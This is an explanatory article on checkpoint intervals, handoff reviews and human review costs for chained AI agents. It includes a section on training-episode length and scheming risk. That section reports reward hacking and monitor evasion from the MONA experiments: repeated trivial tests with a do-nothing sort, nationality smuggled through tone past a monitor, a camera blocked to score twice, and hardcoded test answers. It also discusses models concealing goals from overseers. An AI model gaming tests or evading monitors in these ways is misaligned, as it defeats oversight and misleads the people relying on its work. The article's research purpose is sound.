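# Episode length and human review load in chained AI agents

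## Episodes, handoffs and checkpoints

AI agents are computer programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human guidance. Some of these tasks take hours. The person assigning a long task can let one agent finish it and then inspect the result, or can split the task into shorter stretches, give each to a fresh agent, and have a person check the work before the next agent takes over. The working time between two such checks is the checkpoint interval. The interval determines how much work an agent does before a person checks it and how often a person has to check.

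### Agents and episodes

The word "agent" has no settled definition, so Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists common features in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. A language model does the planning, and tools let the agent act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives memory, a computer interface and web browsers as examples of these tools.

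An agent asked to move a company's invoicing program to a new database does the work itself, whereas a chatbot would explain how to do it. The agent reads the existing code, writes a plan, changes files, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again. It may take hundreds of actions in a row without another message from the user.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning which systems it can reach and what it can do to them, from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides without a human. The interval between checkpoints affects only autonomy. An agent with write access to a company's payment records has the same access whether a person checks on it every half hour or once a day.

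An episode is one agent's uninterrupted stretch of work, from receiving a task to handing over the result. It can last five minutes or a whole night. Researchers who train models also use the word, and in that context it needs a qualifier. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "incentivized episode" for the span of time over which training directly rewards or penalises the consequences of a model's actions, and "beyond-episode goal" for a goal about what happens after that span.

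### Handoffs

A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work from one agent to the next. A chained agent system runs several episodes in sequence, each starting from what the last one handed over. IMDA calls this pattern sequential and describes two others, one in which a supervising agent directs specialists and one in which many agents work at the same time. The sequential pattern suits jobs with a clear order of steps, and its handoffs are obvious places for a person to review the work.

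Engineers have also had a technical reason, separate from supervision, to split up long jobs. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job fills it. In an engineering post, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that models tend to lose coherence as the window fills and that some start wrapping up too early as they near the limit. Its remedy was to reset the window and begin a new episode with a fresh agent, which received a written record of the previous agent's state and the next steps. The alternative is compaction, which continues the same episode. Software condenses the earlier part of the conversation, and the same agent carries on with the shortened history.

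The technical reason for short episodes has weakened. Anthropic dropped the resets when it moved to Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6 it also stopped dividing the work into single features, and its coding agent ran coherently for over two hours. Both models are now old. Teams that still keep episodes short increasingly do so because they want the supervision.

The new agent knows nothing about the job except what the handoff contains. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, includes a sample note in two parts. The first is a mechanical record of which files changed, which test ran last and how it failed. The second is the previous agent's notes on how it understood the problem, what it did, what it was still unsure about and what it recommended doing next. A successor could also get less (just the files as they stand) or more (the full log of everything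 the predecessor did).

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a similar package for restarting a job that has gone off track: one consolidated specification, the raw state and observations, and a clear next action. Keeping these separate lets the new agent distinguish what it must obey from what it must investigate. Even so, some meaning is lost at each handoff. In one of Jarmak's examples, the first stage searches a body of code and passes on only the excerpts it found, so the stage that writes the repair may have no indication that the search was incomplete.

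A human reviewer usually starts from the same package and has reason to read its two halves differently, because the first is a log and the second is an agent's account of its own work.

Agents can hand off work without a person. In Anthropic's set-up, the agents passed files to one another and a separate agent graded the results. Such automated checks can be useful, but they do not count as checkpoints when measuring the interval between human reviews.

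### What happens at a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point where work stops until a person has reviewed it. The agent finishes its episode and writes the handoff. The reviewer recalls what the job is about, reads the work, compares it with what the task required, and then approves, corrects or rejects it.

If the reviewer approves the work, the next agent starts from it as it stands. If the reviewer makes a correction, they change the work or the instructions for what follows before the next agent starts. If the reviewer rejects the work, a new episode begins from the last state a reviewer approved. IMDA suggests matching the form of the response to the case: a yes or no for simple actions, edits for complicated material such as a plan, and a written justification where the risk is high.

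A review takes more steps when the person finds a mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Most went through four stages, which the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. The person checks the outcome and sees a problem, goes back through the history step by step to find the first error, tells the agent how to fix that step, and waits while the agent redoes the rest.

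Checkpoints already passed shorten the search for the source of an error. Suppose the invoicing job has a checkpoint every two hours, and at the third one the reviewer notices that some tax amounts are wrong. The search starts at the second checkpoint, four hours into the job, because a reviewer has already approved everything before it. The reviewer finds that the agent chose the wrong rounding rule five hours in. The first five hours of work stand, but the sixth is rework, which is agent work that must be redone because it was built on an error.

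This relies on an explicit assumption in Zhou and colleagues' model that once a person has verified a step, everything before it counts as correct. But a real reviewer can miss an error at a checkpoint. The error then reaches the next agent with a person's approval, and the next reviewer has less reason to check that work.

A checkpoint also relies on the work actually stopping. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the rejected action, from an effective gate, where the decision changes what runs next. If the second agent starts building on the first agent's output while the reviewer is still reading, the review is advisory, even if the workflow diagram shows a gate. A team can test this by rejecting an action in a safe test environment and checking whether it still runs. Jarmak's own approval queue failed an audit of this kind because missing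 components let scripts bypass the step that should have waited for a person.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that designers specify in advance from reviews that arise during the run, either because an agent asks for help with something unclear or because the coordinating software flags odd behaviour or mounting cost. A checkpoint interval governs only the scheduled reviews. Unscheduled reviews add to the review load, and their number can't be known in advance.

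### Permission prompts, handoff reviews and saved states

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction or inspect the finished product, and sees different information in each case. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out.

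Readers are most likely to confuse a handoff review with a permission prompt, in which the agent asks the user to approve a single action, such as running a command or changing a file, before taking it. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA describes as a case study, reads files freely but by default needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or fetch something from the network. After the user answers, the same agent continues the same task, so the prompt pauses the episode without ending it.

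A handoff review covers a whole stretch of completed work. The reviewer judges whether the result is right and whether someone else can safely build on it. The invoicing agent could pass every permission prompt and still fail this review, because opening a file, editing a function and running a test are all harmless actions, even if the resulting rounding rule is wrong.

LangChain, which makes the agent-building software library LangGraph, documents two separate patterns for pausing a program for human input. The program can pause before a critical action so that a person can approve or reject it, or pause so that a person can review and edit the state of the work before it resumes.

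*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, divides oversight slightly differently, into setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching and interrupting it while it works, and reviewing its work after it has finished. A handoff review is the last kind for the episode, but it comes partway through the whole job, while there is still time to change course.

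The distinction matters in practice because permission prompts are disappearing. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on most of its subscription plans. In this mode an automated check examines each action and blocks the risky ones, and the prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). People still review finished work. At Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic describes, agents run overnight in auto mode and return finished code changes for people to review by morning. A company can therefore remove nearly all its permission prompts without changing its checkpoint interval, and figures on how carefully people answer prompts do not directly apply to how carefully they review a handoff.

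The other confusion is over the word "checkpoint", which to a programmer means a saved copy of a program's state. LangGraph and Claude Code both make checkpoints without involving a reviewer. LangGraph saves one automatically at every step, and a workflow with two working steps in LangChain's documentation produces four. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code takes a snapshot of the user's files before each message the user sends, so that the user can rewind if something goes wrong.

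Saved states make human checkpoints possible. A program has to keep its state while it waits for a reviewer, perhaps overnight, and a rejection is only useful if there is an earlier state to go back to. But the saved copy may be incomplete. Claude Code's snapshots leave out files that the agent changed through shell commands, so a team that rejects an episode and rewinds could find some of the rejected work still there. Anthropic advises keeping a proper version history as well as the snapshots.

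### A 40-hour job

Suppose the invoicing job takes 40 hours of agent running time, not counting time an agent spends waiting for its reviewer. A person might need far longer to do the same work. Suppose also that every handoff in the chain is a checkpoint, so the checkpoint interval equals the length of an episode. Five quantities then describe the arrangement.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
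| H | Length of the whole job, in agent working time | 40 hours |
| L | Checkpoint interval: agent working time between two human reviews | to be chosen |
| F | Fixed review cost: human time that every review takes, however little there is to read | 15 minutes |
| v | Per-item review cost: human time that grows with the amount of work read | 3 minutes per agent hour |
| M | Mean time between errors: average agent working time before an error that spoils the work built on it | 8 hours |

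All the values are assumed round numbers, and anyone with a real job would have to use their own. F covers tasks such as opening the files and remembering where the job had got to, which a reviewer has to do even when the agent has made little progress. M counts only errors that later work inherits, such as the wrong rounding rule, and leaves out errors like a misspelt comment in the code. M is an average, so a particular eight-hour stretch may contain no such error, or two.

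L is the only one of the five that the person planning the job sets directly. With a checkpoint every 8 hours, the job needs 5 reviews, including a last one of the finished program. With a checkpoint every 2 hours it needs 20, and with one every 30 minutes it needs 80. These counts assume that reviewers send nothing back, because redone work would add more reviews.

Short intervals between checkpoints limit how far ahead an agent learns to plan, provided that its training episodes are equally short. They also expose errors before much other work depends on them, but each interval needs a reviewer.

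## What a shorter episode is meant to achieve

The safety case for short episodes concerns how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The later the score arrives, the further ahead the model has to plan to earn it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, because a model whose only goal is a high score on its present task gains nothing by waiting.

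### The incentivized episode

The length of the incentivized episode depends on when the training scores arrive and which actions they affect. In Carlsmith's example, a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July 2023. Its incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because training cannot adjust the model in response to anything that happens after the run ends. The episode may be far shorter. If every score arrives within ten minutes and affects only the actions taken in those ten minutes, the incentivized episode lasts ten minutes.

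Developers also use "episode" for any convenient unit, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and warns against assuming that it matches the incentivized episode. He describes a game in which each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training rewards only what happens within the day, the agent should learn to take the point. Krueger and colleagues ran this test in 2020. Simple policy-gradient agents, which training adjusts directly towards higher-scoring actions, took the point. But with some settings, another common algorithm, Q-learning, produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though in theory it ignored rewards from later days. So to identify the incentivized episode, a developer has to look at how the training works, and preferably test it.

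### Why longer training episodes might matter

However long an episode is, training never directly rewards a goal that extends beyond it. Carlsmith compares a model trained on five-minute episodes with one trained on month-long episodes. Training puts no direct pressure on either model to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and either would lose reward if it sacrificed performance in the current episode for their sake.

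He still thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a schemer needs both a distant goal and habits of thought that serve it, such as tracing long-run consequences and predicting them well. A model trained on month-long tasks will already have more of these habits. He also has an intuition that a model used to caring about a month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one used to caring about five minutes, but he calls this very hazy and does not know how to justify it.

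Episode length also matters for a model with no goals beyond the episode. A model whose only goal is a high score has a reason to help seize control of the scoring process if the attempt would raise its score before the episode ends. Shortening the episode from a month to two hours leaves less time for such an attempt to succeed. This argument is the sturdier of the two because it doesn't depend on a theory of how goals form.

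Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human model would scheme if developers trained it with standard 2023 methods on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. This personal estimate assumes long-horizon training, so it does not isolate the effect of episode length.

Developers can also use short episodes to instil long-term goals, which Carlsmith treats as a separate risk. A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year for each training score. It could instead score short stretches of work by how likely they seem to raise profit in a year. The episode stays short, but the evaluator's forecasts determine how far ahead the model plans. An evaluator may also correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it does to others along the way. A score given after three years could have counted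 that harm. The forecast cannot distinguish the goal the company intended from a worse one that looks the same at the time of scoring.

### How much short-horizon agents could do

Carlsmith thinks limiting episode length would not rule out most useful work, at least in AI safety research. Models without long-term goals could still write papers under fairly quick supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs in a codebase and carry out brief security tests.

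Longer projects depend on a reviewer being able to recognise good steps that they could not have invented. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes next steps and cares only about the reward for each proposal. If the person can reliably tell good steps from bad ones, the AI gets the most reward by proposing good ones, and the person reaches a goal that they could not have planned for and that the AI never cared about. A chained agent system with a reviewer at each handoff has the same structure. The reviewer has to judge whether the last stretch of work brought the invoicing program closer to completion, but doesn't need to be able to write the program.

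Carlsmith acknowledges several reasons for doubt. Some important tasks may be too hard even to check. Developers may not control their models' goals well enough to produce a model that cares only about the short term, and anyone who had such a model might easily turn it into a long-term planner. Training long-horizon agents directly may also work better, in which case competitors will do it.

### When a checkpoint really ends an episode

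A checkpoint shortens the incentivized episode only if the training score stops there along with the work.

Suppose a developer trains a model on jobs like the 40-hour invoicing job, with a checkpoint every 2 hours that divides each job into 20 stretches. In one design, the reviewer grades each stretch at its handoff, and training uses that grade to adjust the model's behaviour only in that stretch. Nothing that happens in hour 3 affects what the model learns from hour 1, so the incentivized episode is two hours of agent working time.

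In the other design, reviewers stop the work at the same 20 points and approve, correct or reject it, but training doesn't use their judgements. After hour 40 the developer tests the finished program, and the result counts towards every action in all 20 stretches, so an action in the first hour is rewarded for a result 39 hours later. The incentivized episode is the whole job, and it takes more than 40 hours of calendar time because it includes the time spent waiting for reviewers.

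Starting each stretch with a fresh agent does not change this, because all 20 agents run on the same model, and training adjusts that model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, notes that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can take in and what the system remembers between sessions can all vary independently. The length of the incentivized episode can also vary independently of these, so a developer can empty the context window every two hours and still train over forty-hour episodes.

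Episode length makes a practical difference when early work affects how people judge later work. Suppose the agent in the fourth stretch writes the tests for the tax calculations, and an agent in the twelfth stretch writes the calculations. If the final score depends on passing those tests, training over the whole job favours easy tests, because they let faulty calculations pass. If each stretch is graded at the handoff instead, the reward for writing the tests depends only on how the reviewer at hour 8 rates them.

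A developer can also start with the handoff design and lose its benefit without noticing:

- The training algorithm may add up the 20 grades and credit early stretches with later ones. The agent writing the tests then gains from a good review at hour 24.
- A reviewer may lower the grade from hour 8 after a fault comes to light in hour 30. This seems only fair, but it lets a consequence from hour 30 shape what the model learns from hour 8.
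- The developer may train several versions on two-hour grades and then release the one that does best on whole jobs. Carlsmith gives the example of training 1,000 StarCraft players over 100 games each and keeping whichever does best in the last game, which favours players that sacrifice earlier games. He expects such selection to be a weaker force than direct training.

A reviewer who only predicts what will happen later does not lengthen the incentivized episode, because Carlsmith's definition counts only consequences that have actually occurred. He admits that this distinction becomes philosophically awkward if the predictions are nearly perfect.

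Most companies that choose a checkpoint interval buy their model rather than train it, and pausing the model every two hours doesn't change how it was trained. Some developers deliberately train agents on longer episodes. *KLong* (2026), for instance, describes an agent for extremely long tasks that was trained by reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. Stopping such an agent every two hours still limits what it can do between reviews and helps the company catch errors early, but it doesn't give the agent a two-hour planning horizon. To know whether the agent has one, the company would have to ask the developer how far back in time the training rewards reached, and whether the developer will later train on the outcomes of customers' jobs.

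### The MONA experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested something close to the handoff design on a small scale in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They were trying to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would earn the high score alone.

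Let rᵢ be the reward at step i of a task with T steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to increase

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

sometimes with less weight on the later terms. MONA adjusts it to increase rᵢ alone. An agent trained only on immediate results would be of little use for long tasks, so rᵢ can include an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In the main experiments both methods received identical rewards, and only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of a training boundary, which is what the handoff design needs.

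In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The researchers instructed the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to cheat. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower on the training reward but higher on good-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

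In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that scored higher than cash flow alone allowed and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers swapped the nationality on otherwise unchanged applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent stayed at about the best score possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

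The first two experiments had only two steps each, while the third used a grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. The researchers varied the training horizon, which is the number of future steps that training takes into account, and the agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data they released for a neural-network version of this experiment. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA, where it did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started one set of runs with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. At least on a grid, then, a short training horizon can undo this kind of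 behaviour as well as prevent it.

In another variation, the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the longer the training horizon could be before the agent learned to cheat. The safe length therefore depended on the shortest available hack. Nobody knows that in advance for a real job, so the researchers recommend a conservative guess.

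### What the short horizon costs in performance

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, because it does not try to maximise total reward. It also misses good strategies that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players first thought was a blunder. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the models of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and presented it as preparation for much stronger models.

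How much performance the agent keeps depends heavily on the overseer. When the researchers made the approval noisier on the grid, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, which is closer to what a real project would have. He observed no cheating in the best run, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilots, mostly single runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. As Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The drop in performance may also shrink with more training.

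Approval stops working as a safeguard once it depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model complete each job and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality influenced the decisions again. A reviewer on the invoicing job would make the same mistake by letting another agent finish the program in a test environment and grading the handoff by the result.

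A step in the language-model experiments was a single response, far shorter than a two-hour stretch of work, which contains hundreds of actions. Those actions all count as one step if the reviewer grades only the handoff, and MONA does not prevent cheating within a step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* that some MONA agents wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test. In the discussion under that post, Shah suggested steps of perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions for an agent that operates a computer, which is probably much less than two hours of work. The researchers also tried to test cooperation between agents by having two of them bid against each other in repeated auctions, but even ordinary reinforcement learning failed to produce lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

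MONA is in some tension with Carlsmith's argument. It uses far-sighted approval to get long-term usefulness out of short training episodes, which is close to the practice he warns could instil long-term goals. A team that adopts the handoff design would reduce the incentive for hacks that span multiple stretches, but what its reviewers reward might still teach the model to care about the distant future.

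### Goals that outgrow the episode

Shorter episodes limit which outcomes are rewarded in training, but they do not determine what a model ends up wanting. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time rather than just within the ten minutes, since both goals produce the same behaviour during that time. He compares this with evolution, which never selected anyone for effects a trillion years away but still produced people who care about them. The MONA team accepts this point in *MONA three month later*, an update on the paper. They write that the method does not directly address goals that generalise badly from training and could help with scheming only indirectly, for example by keeping models from learning to hide their reasoning.

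*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a 2026 forum post, gives a reason why a model's goals might extend beyond the current episode, however short it is. Training text usually refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its running copies were one individual. A model that comes to want reward may therefore want it for every copy, including those in later episodes. If a model seeks reward for its own sake, the post estimates a 55% chance that it cares only about reward in the current episode and a 45% chance that it also cares about reward beyond it.

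Chained training might also help by penalizing a model for acting on such wider goals. According to the same post, isolated training episodes put little pressure on a model to drop these goals, because acting on them rarely lowers its reward. In a chain with grades at each handoff, a model that neglected its own task to help its successors would lose reward. That could train the wider goal away, or teach the model to conceal it until training is over.

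Even a model with short-term goals might not act on them as expected. *Open Problems with Myopia* compares agents that cannot tell which situation they are in to selfish people who agree on fair rules because they do not know which position in society they will occupy. By the same logic, an agent unsure whether it is in training or deployment might deceive its overseers because it expects to gain more than it loses.

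How much any of this changes with episode length is unknown. No study has measured how the chance of a beyond-episode goal varies as training episodes get longer. The camera experiment comes closest, but it measured cheating rather than goals, and its episode lengths were counted in moves on a grid. The relationship may not be smooth, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. They also note that a short-sighted agent can carry out a long hack without planning it if the first part happens to earn reward by itself. They think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but it means nobody can say that a four-hour episode is twice as risky as a two-hour one.

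### An upper limit on episode length

Without such a measurement, the risk from long horizons cannot be given a per-hour value and included in a calculation. Review costs and the mean time between errors can be included, but neither changes if the developer switches from grading each two-hour stretch to grading the whole 40-hour job. A formula based on them alone can even be misleading. As agents make fewer errors, there is less rework to prevent, so the formula yields longer episodes, yet long-range planning would be most worrying in a highly capable agent.

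The person planning the job therefore has to set an upper limit on episode length separately, based on a judgement about risk. Farquhar and colleagues' advice on step size suggests, as a starting point, that an episode should be no longer than the reviewer can evaluate accurately, and safely shorter than the time the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. If a reviewer of the invoicing job can judge four hours of code accurately but not eight, the limit is four hours at most. If the agent could redirect customers' payments within half an hour, even a two-hour limit is too long, and removing its access to the payment records makes more sense than reviewing its work every few minutes.

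A developer should apply the limit to the incentivized episode. A company that only runs the model can apply it to the working episode, but this only restricts the damage an agent could do and does not change what the model learned to plan for. Either way, a low limit means more human reviews, unless some episodes end without one.

As long as every episode ends in a checkpoint, the checkpoint interval is the shorter of the episode limit and the lowest-cost interval. With a four-hour limit, for example, a lowest-cost interval of six hours would be cut to four, but an interval of one hour would stay the same.

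## Measuring what a review costs: fixed and per-item parts

To find the lowest-cost interval, the person planning the job has to know how much human time a review takes. For a review that covers L hours of agent work, with fixed cost F and per-item cost v,

review time = F + vL

On the invoicing job, a review of two hours' work takes 15 + 3 × 2 = 21 minutes.

### What belongs in each part

The fixed part, F, includes the time the reviewer needs to put down other work, find the handoff, open the files, recall the job and look up what earlier reviews decided. The per-item part, v, covers reading the changed files, testing them, and tracing where a suspicious value came from. When a task could go in either part, it helps to ask whether it would take twice as long if the agent had worked twice as long.

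In older software inspections, much of the fixed part, F, was scheduled work. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives typical figures of 2 staff-hours for planning and half an hour for a kick-off, in addition to reading at about one 300-word page an hour. Reviewers today mostly skip the planning, so F is now largely the effort of remembering.

Timings from medicine show the same split. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians took a median of 56, 53 and 55 seconds to go from reading to acting when the reply was short, medium or long. The time they then spent drafting rose from 43 to 74 to 145 seconds. They were writing replies rather than checking an agent's work, so the pattern is more useful here than the numbers.

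The value of v depends heavily on what the reviewer reads. Three minutes per agent hour might be enough for the changed files and the handoff note, but not for the agent's full log. *SearchAuditor* (2026) had people find the mistakes in failed runs by search agents. These runs averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (word fragments), which is roughly 50,000 words, or over three hours of ordinary reading per run. The paper describes this as far too slow, so it used a language model to suggest where to look first.

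v also depends on how fast the agent works, because it is human time per agent hour. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cites an example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to draft work that would take an expert 404 minutes, and reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. That is about 24 minutes of review for each minute the model worked, so the 3 minutes per hour assumed for the invoicing job looks optimistic. If a new model does the same work in half the time, v doubles and F stays the same, so a team should measure v again whenever it changes models.

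### Timing reviews and fitting a line

A team can estimate both parts by timing reviews of different sizes and fitting a straight line. Suppose four reviews on the invoicing job, covering 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours of agent work, took 18, 23, 24 and 40 minutes. Write xᵢ for the agent hours in each review, tᵢ for the minutes it took, and x̄ and t̄ for the averages. The least-squares line has

v = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

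F = t̄ − v x̄

Here x̄ is 3.75 hours and t̄ is 26.25 minutes. Dividing the sums gives v = 86.25 / 28.75 = 3 minutes per agent hour, so F is 26.25 − 3 × 3.75 = 15 minutes. A real estimate needs many more than four reviews.

The amount of work covered by each review has to vary. If every review covers two hours and takes 21 minutes, then F = 15 minutes with v = 3 minutes per hour fits perfectly, but so does F = 5 with v = 8, and the two pairs give very different totals at other intervals. Assigning the sizes at random is also better, because teams tend to check difficult work more often, which makes short stretches look slow to review for reasons unrelated to F.

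Review time should include only the time the reviewer spends working. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that Meta records how long its engineers look at a change on screen. SmartBear's review tool has done the same since 2006 to spot people who approve a change without really reading it. But a screen timer misses the minutes a reviewer spends getting back into the job before opening the page, which are part of F. Asking reviewers to start a timer when they stop their other work would include those minutes.

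Anything a team shows a reviewer can add to the reading time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers who saw AI-written patches for their own comments spent 5.5% longer looking at the change. The increase disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches by default.

One older experiment comes close to measuring F directly. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues had 28 developers and students review the same change of about 100 lines. Half received it as one request and half as two, so the second group had to open a review twice. Excluding breaks, the second group took 802 seconds on average and the first took 853. The difference was not statistically significant, and times varied enough between participants that the second request could have taken up to about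 four extra minutes.

That is well short of 15 minutes, but these reviewers had just trained on the program and took the two requests back to back, so they had almost nothing to recall. A reviewer who returns to the invoicing job after several hours on something else has much more to recall. F therefore probably depends on the gap between reviews, and a team should measure it under its real working conditions.

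### Waiting is a delay, not effort

Most published figures on review time measure how long a change sat in the system, not how long someone spent reviewing it. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) distinguishes the delay before a reviewer first responds, the duration from request to conclusion, and the speed in lines per hour. The delay and the duration both include time when nobody is reading.

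Fitting a line to review durations can give misleading estimates, as data from an experiment at the Indian company Tata 1mg shows. In *DeputyDev* (2025), the correlation between the number of changed lines and the review time was 0.095, 0.004 and 0.052 in three groups of pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Average times ranged from 198 to 278 hours, but the medians were all under an hour, so a few requests that sat for weeks dominate the averages. A line fitted to such data would put v near zero and F at several days. *DeputyDev* also reports far more time per line for small changes and attributes this to fixed overhead such as switching tasks. That explanation is reasonable, but waiting would produce the same pattern.

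Merge times are still hard to interpret when coding agents write the pull requests, because they don't measure how long anyone spent reading. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests went through within six minutes of creation, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

Waiting still matters to whoever needs the finished program. The blog post *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a 30-minute bug fix takes five hours to get through a colleague's review, nearly all of it waiting. If every checkpoint on the invoicing job added five hours of waiting, a 2-hour interval would add 100 hours to the calendar and take 7 hours of human effort, while an 8-hour interval would add 25 hours and take 3.25 hours of effort. A team should track the two totals separately,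 because hiring a reviewer who answers faster shortens the wait without changing F or v.

### The total for a job

A job of H hours with a checkpoint every L hours needs H/L reviews, and each takes F + vL. The review load is therefore

(H/L)(F + vL) = HF/L + vH

The second term does not contain L. If the reviewer reads every item once, reading 40 hours of work takes 2 hours in total, whether it arrives in 80 pieces or 5. Only the fixed part grows as the intervals get shorter. It takes 20 hours at 30-minute intervals, 5 hours at 2-hour intervals and 1.25 hours at 8-hour intervals, for totals of 22, 7 and 3.25 hours.

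The savings in human time shrink quickly as checkpoints get further apart. Lengthening the interval from 30 minutes to 2 hours saves 15 hours, and lengthening it from 2 hours to 8 saves another 3.75. Dropping every checkpoint except the last, at hour 40, saves only one hour more. Saving review time is a strong reason not to stop an agent every half hour, but a weak reason to let it run beyond a day.

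### Rereading everything, or only checking the result

The formula assumes that a reviewer who has approved something never reads it again. That won't hold if a change in one place can break something elsewhere, or if a different person reviews each time and has to catch up. At the other extreme, a reviewer may look only at the agent's final output.

Take rereading first. At the first checkpoint the reviewer reads L hours of work, at the second 2L, and so on up to H. With n = H/L reviews, the reading adds up to

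vL(1 + 2 + … + n) = vH²/2L + vH/2

For short intervals the first term dominates, so total reading time grows with the square of the job's length and doubles when the interval halves. On the invoicing job, reading takes 81 hours at 30-minute intervals, excluding the fixed time each review takes.

Suppose a reviewer who checks only the final output of each episode spends a constant 1.5 minutes on each check, the time it takes to read half an hour of work. The table gives the total human hours under each pattern, including F.

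| Checkpoint interval | Reads new work once | Rereads everything | Checks final output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22 | 101 | 22 |
| 2 hours | 7 | 26 | 5.5 |
| 8 hours | 3.25 | 7.25 | 1.4 |
| 40 hours | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.3 |

Checking only the output makes long episodes seem to need very little review time. A single review of the whole job takes under 17 minutes, but only because the reviewer skips the two hours of reading. The reviewer might run the invoicing program on a few sample invoices, see correct totals, and never learn that the agent had loosened a tax test in hour 9 to make it pass.

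Most teams will fall between these patterns. If the reviewer rereads a tenth of the earlier work each time, the total rises from 22 to about 30 hours with reviews every 30 minutes, and from 3.25 to about 3.7 hours with reviews every 8 hours. A team can use its own timings to tell which pattern it follows. If late reviews take longer than early ones that cover the same number of agent hours, reviewers are rereading earlier work. If the fitted v is close to zero, they are probably looking only at the result.

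### Whether reading gets harder as the work gets longer

A straight line also assumes that the eighth hour of work takes no longer to review than the first. Testing this assumption is useful only if the reviewer is equally likely to find an error in either hour, because anyone can keep v constant by reading less carefully.

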